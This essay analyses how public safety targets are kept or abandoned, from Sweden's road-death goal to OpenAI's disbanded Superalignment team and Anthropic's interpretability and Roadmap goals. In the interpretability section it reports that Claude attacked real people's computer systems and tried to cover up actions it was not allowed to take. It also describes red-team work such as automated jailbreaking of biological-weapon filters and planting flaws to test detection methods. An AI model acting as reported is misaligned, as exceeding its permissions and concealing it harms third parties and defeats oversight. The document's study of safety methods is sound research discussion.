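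It remains unclear exactly how much the vision contributed to road safety in Sweden. Other countries also made their roads safer, and Craens and colleagues accept that lower alcohol consumption and foreign inventions may have helped Sweden. Their interviewees had worked on the policy, so they had good reason to think well of it. The policy never bound local authorities, and some rural ones did not fully adopt it.

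Sweden did not punish its road agencies for missing targets, and in Swedish government a missed target is often a reason to provide more money. That probably made officials more willing to admit what had gone wrong, and gave them less reason to falsify figures than English hospital managers had. Cars also stayed on the road when targets were missed, so Vision Zero is a precedent for an aspirational target, but not for a limit that decides whether a developer may release an AI system.

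### Signs that a target is about to be abandoned

Governments usually abandon a target by changing its definition, moving its date, granting exemptions or ending reporting, rather than by announcing the decision. Some of these changes have good reasons, however, and Sweden made several of them without abandoning its target.

| Change | US schools | UK child poverty | Swedish road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
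| Definition | Lower standards for "proficient" in some states | Worklessness and school results in place of income | No suicides in the count from 2010 |
| Date | 2014, then 2020 in some waivers | 2020, then none | 2007, then 2020 for a stricter limit |
| Exemptions | Waivers for 42 states | None | None |
| Reporting | Test results still public, without a federal goal | Income figures still public, without targets | No figure for serious injuries in the 2022 review |

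The clearest warning sign is a change of definition that makes an expected failure disappear. Applying the old definition to the new results shows whether this has happened. By the old definitions, British child poverty was more than twice its limit, while Swedish road deaths would have been only slightly above theirs. The timing of a change is weaker evidence. The Centre for Social Justice had objected to the income measure for years, so it did not invent its criticism to help a government that was about to miss a target. But Duncan Smith's party had voted for that measure in 2010 and dropped it when meeting it became expensive.

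Postponing a target is less worrying when it comes with a better plan. Sweden publicly explained why it had missed its limit, set a lower one, and worked out which measures could achieve it. The American waivers moved the date to 2020 for some states, but nobody had a better idea of how to make every pupil proficient by then.

Each exemption may be reasonable on its own, so the number of exemptions is more informative than any single one. The federal goal still applied to most of the country when ten states had waivers, but it had effectively ended by the time 42 had them, almost two years before Congress repealed it.

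Ending reporting does the most damage, because it stops outsiders from noticing the other changes. Trafikverket's *Analysis of road safety trends 2022* (2023) leaves out serious injuries while statisticians develop a new way to estimate them. Sweden also had a target for serious injuries, so an unexplained gap of several years would have been a bad sign, but the report gives the reason and the dates of the work. The British government kept publishing its income figures, so researchers, charities and the Scottish government could keep using the old measure after ministers dropped the target.

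## What became of AI companies' dated safety goals

An AI company can drop a safety goal by reassigning the people working on it, as OpenAI did in May 2024, whereas British ministers needed an act of Parliament to get rid of their child poverty targets.

### Four years to align superintelligence

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control such a system. It expected existing methods to fail because people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves.

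OpenAI did have a route in outline. A new team, led by the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the head of alignment Jan Leike, would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to set it to work on the rest of the problem. The summary of an interview with Leike, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), adds that this automated researcher had to be trustworthy. Otherwise it could give its makers a method with a hidden flaw. The team planned to:

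1. train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to judge them;
2. search its behaviour and its internal workings automatically for problems;
3. test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught the worst of them.

OpenAI pointed to promising early experiments, but each step was still an open research problem.

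OpenAI's goal was easier to check than most because it had a deadline and OpenAI could not simply declare success. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it was solved, though it did not specify how many researchers it had to convince.

The team's best-known result, published in December 2023, came from experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as people would one day have to supervise superintelligence. After training on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, the much more capable GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 therefore did better than its supervisor but lost some of its own ability.

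### The computing power that never arrived

OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Leike called this "the largest investment in alignment ever made" (quoted in AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). But about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

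The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but Leike also wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources thought the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

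It was hard to hold OpenAI to the promise because nobody had defined it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20% of the computing power each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the ten months before OpenAI disbanded the team, it was due about 17% of a year's worth of the July 2023 capacity under the first schedule, about 4% under the second, and as little as around 1% under the third.

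The promise would also have become less generous over time, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the same amount would be only 2.5% of it by July 2026. OpenAI's experience suggests that the minimum investment Williams and Freund wanted Anthropic to promise would need a yearly amount and a check by someone outside the team's management.

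Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for more powerful future models. OpenAI later broke up a separate seven-person team whose job was to promote the company's mission, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

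OpenAI has abandoned its four-year goal in practice, though its announcement of the goal carries no notice of withdrawal. The deadline is still seven months away, and OpenAI said from the start that many teams would contribute. But it had called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", and it disbanded that team after less than a quarter of the four years.

A public goal may not be enough to make a company provide the resources to meet it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the resources it was promised, so the outcome does not show that the problem was too hard to solve in four years. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks went better partly because its policy made the safeguards a condition of releasing its models, whereas OpenAI could keep releasing products however little progress the Superalignment team made.

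### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The goal's date seems to be based more on the danger than on the state of the research. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. His forecast was less optimistic than the goal. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. Researchers might be able to detect most problems in ordinary models sooner, but the goal's deadline was still much earlier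 than the forecast.

Researchers had some of the methods they needed to meet the goal. They had learned to find "features", combinations of a model's artificial neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept, and identified more than 30 million in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. Researchers had also traced a few "circuits", groups of features that carry out steps in a model's reasoning. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability.

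Such experiments would be the most practical way to check the goal. If one team planted 50 flaws and others found 40, Anthropic could report a detection rate of 80%. But flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones, and without a list of them, nobody can tell whether most have been found.

Anthropic's goal in February 2026 was more modest. It aimed to use interpretability to learn something about its models that it could not learn from their behaviour alone. It was only moderately confident of doing this by October, partly because studying a new model's internals could take longer than the time available before release. By October, the safety documents for all its recent models included evidence from interpretability. This is progress, but a method can provide useful evidence and still miss most problems.

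On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Claude had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. Lindsey says the techniques for monitoring a model's internals still need to be improved and evaluated.

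Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they can measure progress. Neel Nanda, a member of that team, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that researchers should use interpretability alongside other methods rather than treat it as the only way to detect deception.

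The change of priorities may help Anthropic catch more problems, but it makes a complete account of how models work less likely. Anthropic will very probably miss Amodei's goal if "by 2027" means by the start of the year, but has another year if the phrase means by the end. Amodei had hoped interpretability would win a race against more capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that developers had to slow the improvement of AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

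### The first results from Anthropic's Roadmap

The goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which replaced stricter promises about safeguards, are much smaller and have deadlines of weeks or months. The table covers the goals Anthropic had closed by 19 October, the date of the latest entry in its log. Their original wording comes from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Stated confidence | Target date | Result |
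|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | None given | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | None given | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security |
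| Build a prototype that proves which model weights produced an output | None given | 30 September 2026 | Prototype running |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the public reward programme | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | High for some parts, moderate for others | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired 19 October |

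The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic compared its automated system with outsiders who had tried to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. There were 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. The three results for each question are probably related, but even if we count only eight independent contests, an equally matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning them all.

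The result is narrower than the goal, which also mentioned chemical weapons. Beating the best single submission on each question is also slightly different from matching the "collective" abilities of hundreds of people, who might find a wider variety of jailbreaks. The test measured only attack, and how much safer the models become depends on how many of the new jailbreaks Anthropic can block and whether criminals build similar systems.

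The security goal is harder to judge. Anthropic postponed it in May to put staff on more immediate security improvements. The delay looks reasonable, because the original plan had allowed about six months for each project to answer its main questions. At that point, Anthropic doubted that it could run its work on isolated networks within a year or two. By October it had built trial environments and measured how much they slowed people down, and it planned to put some systems into isolated environments soon. It had therefore learned something that changed its plans, which was the purpose of the research.

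The plan had also included simulating physical security, but Anthropic set that part aside in favour of other work. On the day it called the goal broadly achieved, it added the physical security of its data centres to another goal, due in July 2027. It also renamed the other project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it no longer thinks it needs a method as strict as proof. The prototype has caught one rare and harmless error so far.

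### Who grades the results

Anthropic grades itself on these goals and has changed some of them. For example, it had promised to publish any new version of Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, within 90 days of updating it internally. In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after it starts using a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. If Anthropic revised the document in January and first used such a model in June, the old deadline would fall in April and the new one around the end of August.

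Some goals are also nearly impossible to fail to meet. After the report on customers' data, Anthropic promised either to set a new goal or to announce that it wouldn't. It announced that it wouldn't, explaining that a major project on the subject was already under way and that internal processes would keep it moving without a public deadline. Another goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why there isn't one.

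Anthropic keeps the old wording, the changes and its reasons for them public, so outsiders can disagree with its grades. But outsiders have less information than its staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, who see an unredacted version.

Even an independent grader could not use these goals to work out how far the risk has fallen, because meeting them means writing reports, building prototypes and finding jailbreaks. Anthropic assesses the risk separately, still in words rather than numbers. Its August 2026 Risk Report calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe if they did. Meeting a goal might change either judgement a little, but readers could not tell by how much.

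Anthropic has an aim similar to OpenAI's. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a yearly series, lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the first of five pillars for judging the company's progress. Mowshowitz responded with a section headed "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". Anthropic makes this assessment itself, with closing comments from the trust, whereas OpenAI had at least said in 2023 that success would require convincing other researchers.

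### Retiring the alignment goal

The goal on Claude's Constitution was the only one in the Roadmap devoted to alignment. Under it, Anthropic would keep the published constitution current, check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with that document, and assess how its models behaved. It would also test its arguments that the models were safe, probably by seeing whether its methods could detect models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

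Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. It reported that the check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so it had stopped running the check routinely. When it repeated the check on another sample, it again found nothing.

Dropping a redundant check is a sensible use of what Anthropic learned, provided that the check worked. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the data contained a serious conflict. If the check catches nine in ten conflicts, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If it catches only one in five, the chance is still about 17%. Anthropic designed the check to find conflicts that Claude could detect, so it might well miss any that Claude overlooks. Planting some bad examples in the data would show how often the check catches them, and so how much a clean result should lower the estimated chance of a conflict.

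The same problem affects other ways of looking for misalignment. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, but that "failure to do so tells us little". Finding nothing wrong in the data also did not guarantee that a model would behave well. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report on unintended actions by Claude, in tests and in the company's own use, that came out ten days before the company retired the goal.

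The lack of findings explains why Anthropic dropped the data check, and that decision looks like learning. It doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the testing of its safety arguments. Anthropic admitted that this testing was less extensive than it had intended. The work was unfinished at the deadline, but it was useful enough to appear in the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic could have given the testing a new date. Instead it withdrew the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective, and promised to publish more of its thinking. Leaving the testing without a deadline looks more like retreat, at least until a new goal replaces the old one.

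No dated goal for alignment itself remains. The closest is Anthropic's goal to keep central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. These searches could detect a misaligned model but would not make misalignment less likely.

### Goals with a route and goals without one

Anthropic finished or largely finished six of the seven goals in the table, and it could see how to approach all of them. OpenAI abandoned a goal that depended on several unsolved problems, and Amodei's interpretability goal is not close to being met. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies do better with goals they think they can achieve.

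This is not a fair comparison, however, because OpenAI gave itself four years to solve one of the hardest problems in the field, while some of Anthropic's goals needed only a few weeks of work. A company that sets modest goals will meet more of them, and it might have done some of the work without announcing a goal. The Superalignment team was also short of computing power, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with its full share.

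Knowing how to meet a goal did not guarantee success either. Anthropic described its existing practices as already fairly similar to what the Constitution goal required, but it did not finish that goal. It finished the jailbreak goal almost three months early, although it had called that goal a research problem whose progress "may be hard to predict". One likely reason is that the jailbreak goal included a test, a comparison with the public reward programme, so staff could tell whether they were getting closer. The Constitution goal did not specify how much testing of the safety arguments would be enough.

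Part of what OpenAI's old plan relied on may soon exist. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI. OpenAI had hoped to have an automated alignment researcher in time to solve the alignment problem by July of that year. There is still no reliable way to tell whether such a researcher is trustworthy. Anthropic's Roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures the company expects to have in place by then, although it has retired the goal that set a date for them.
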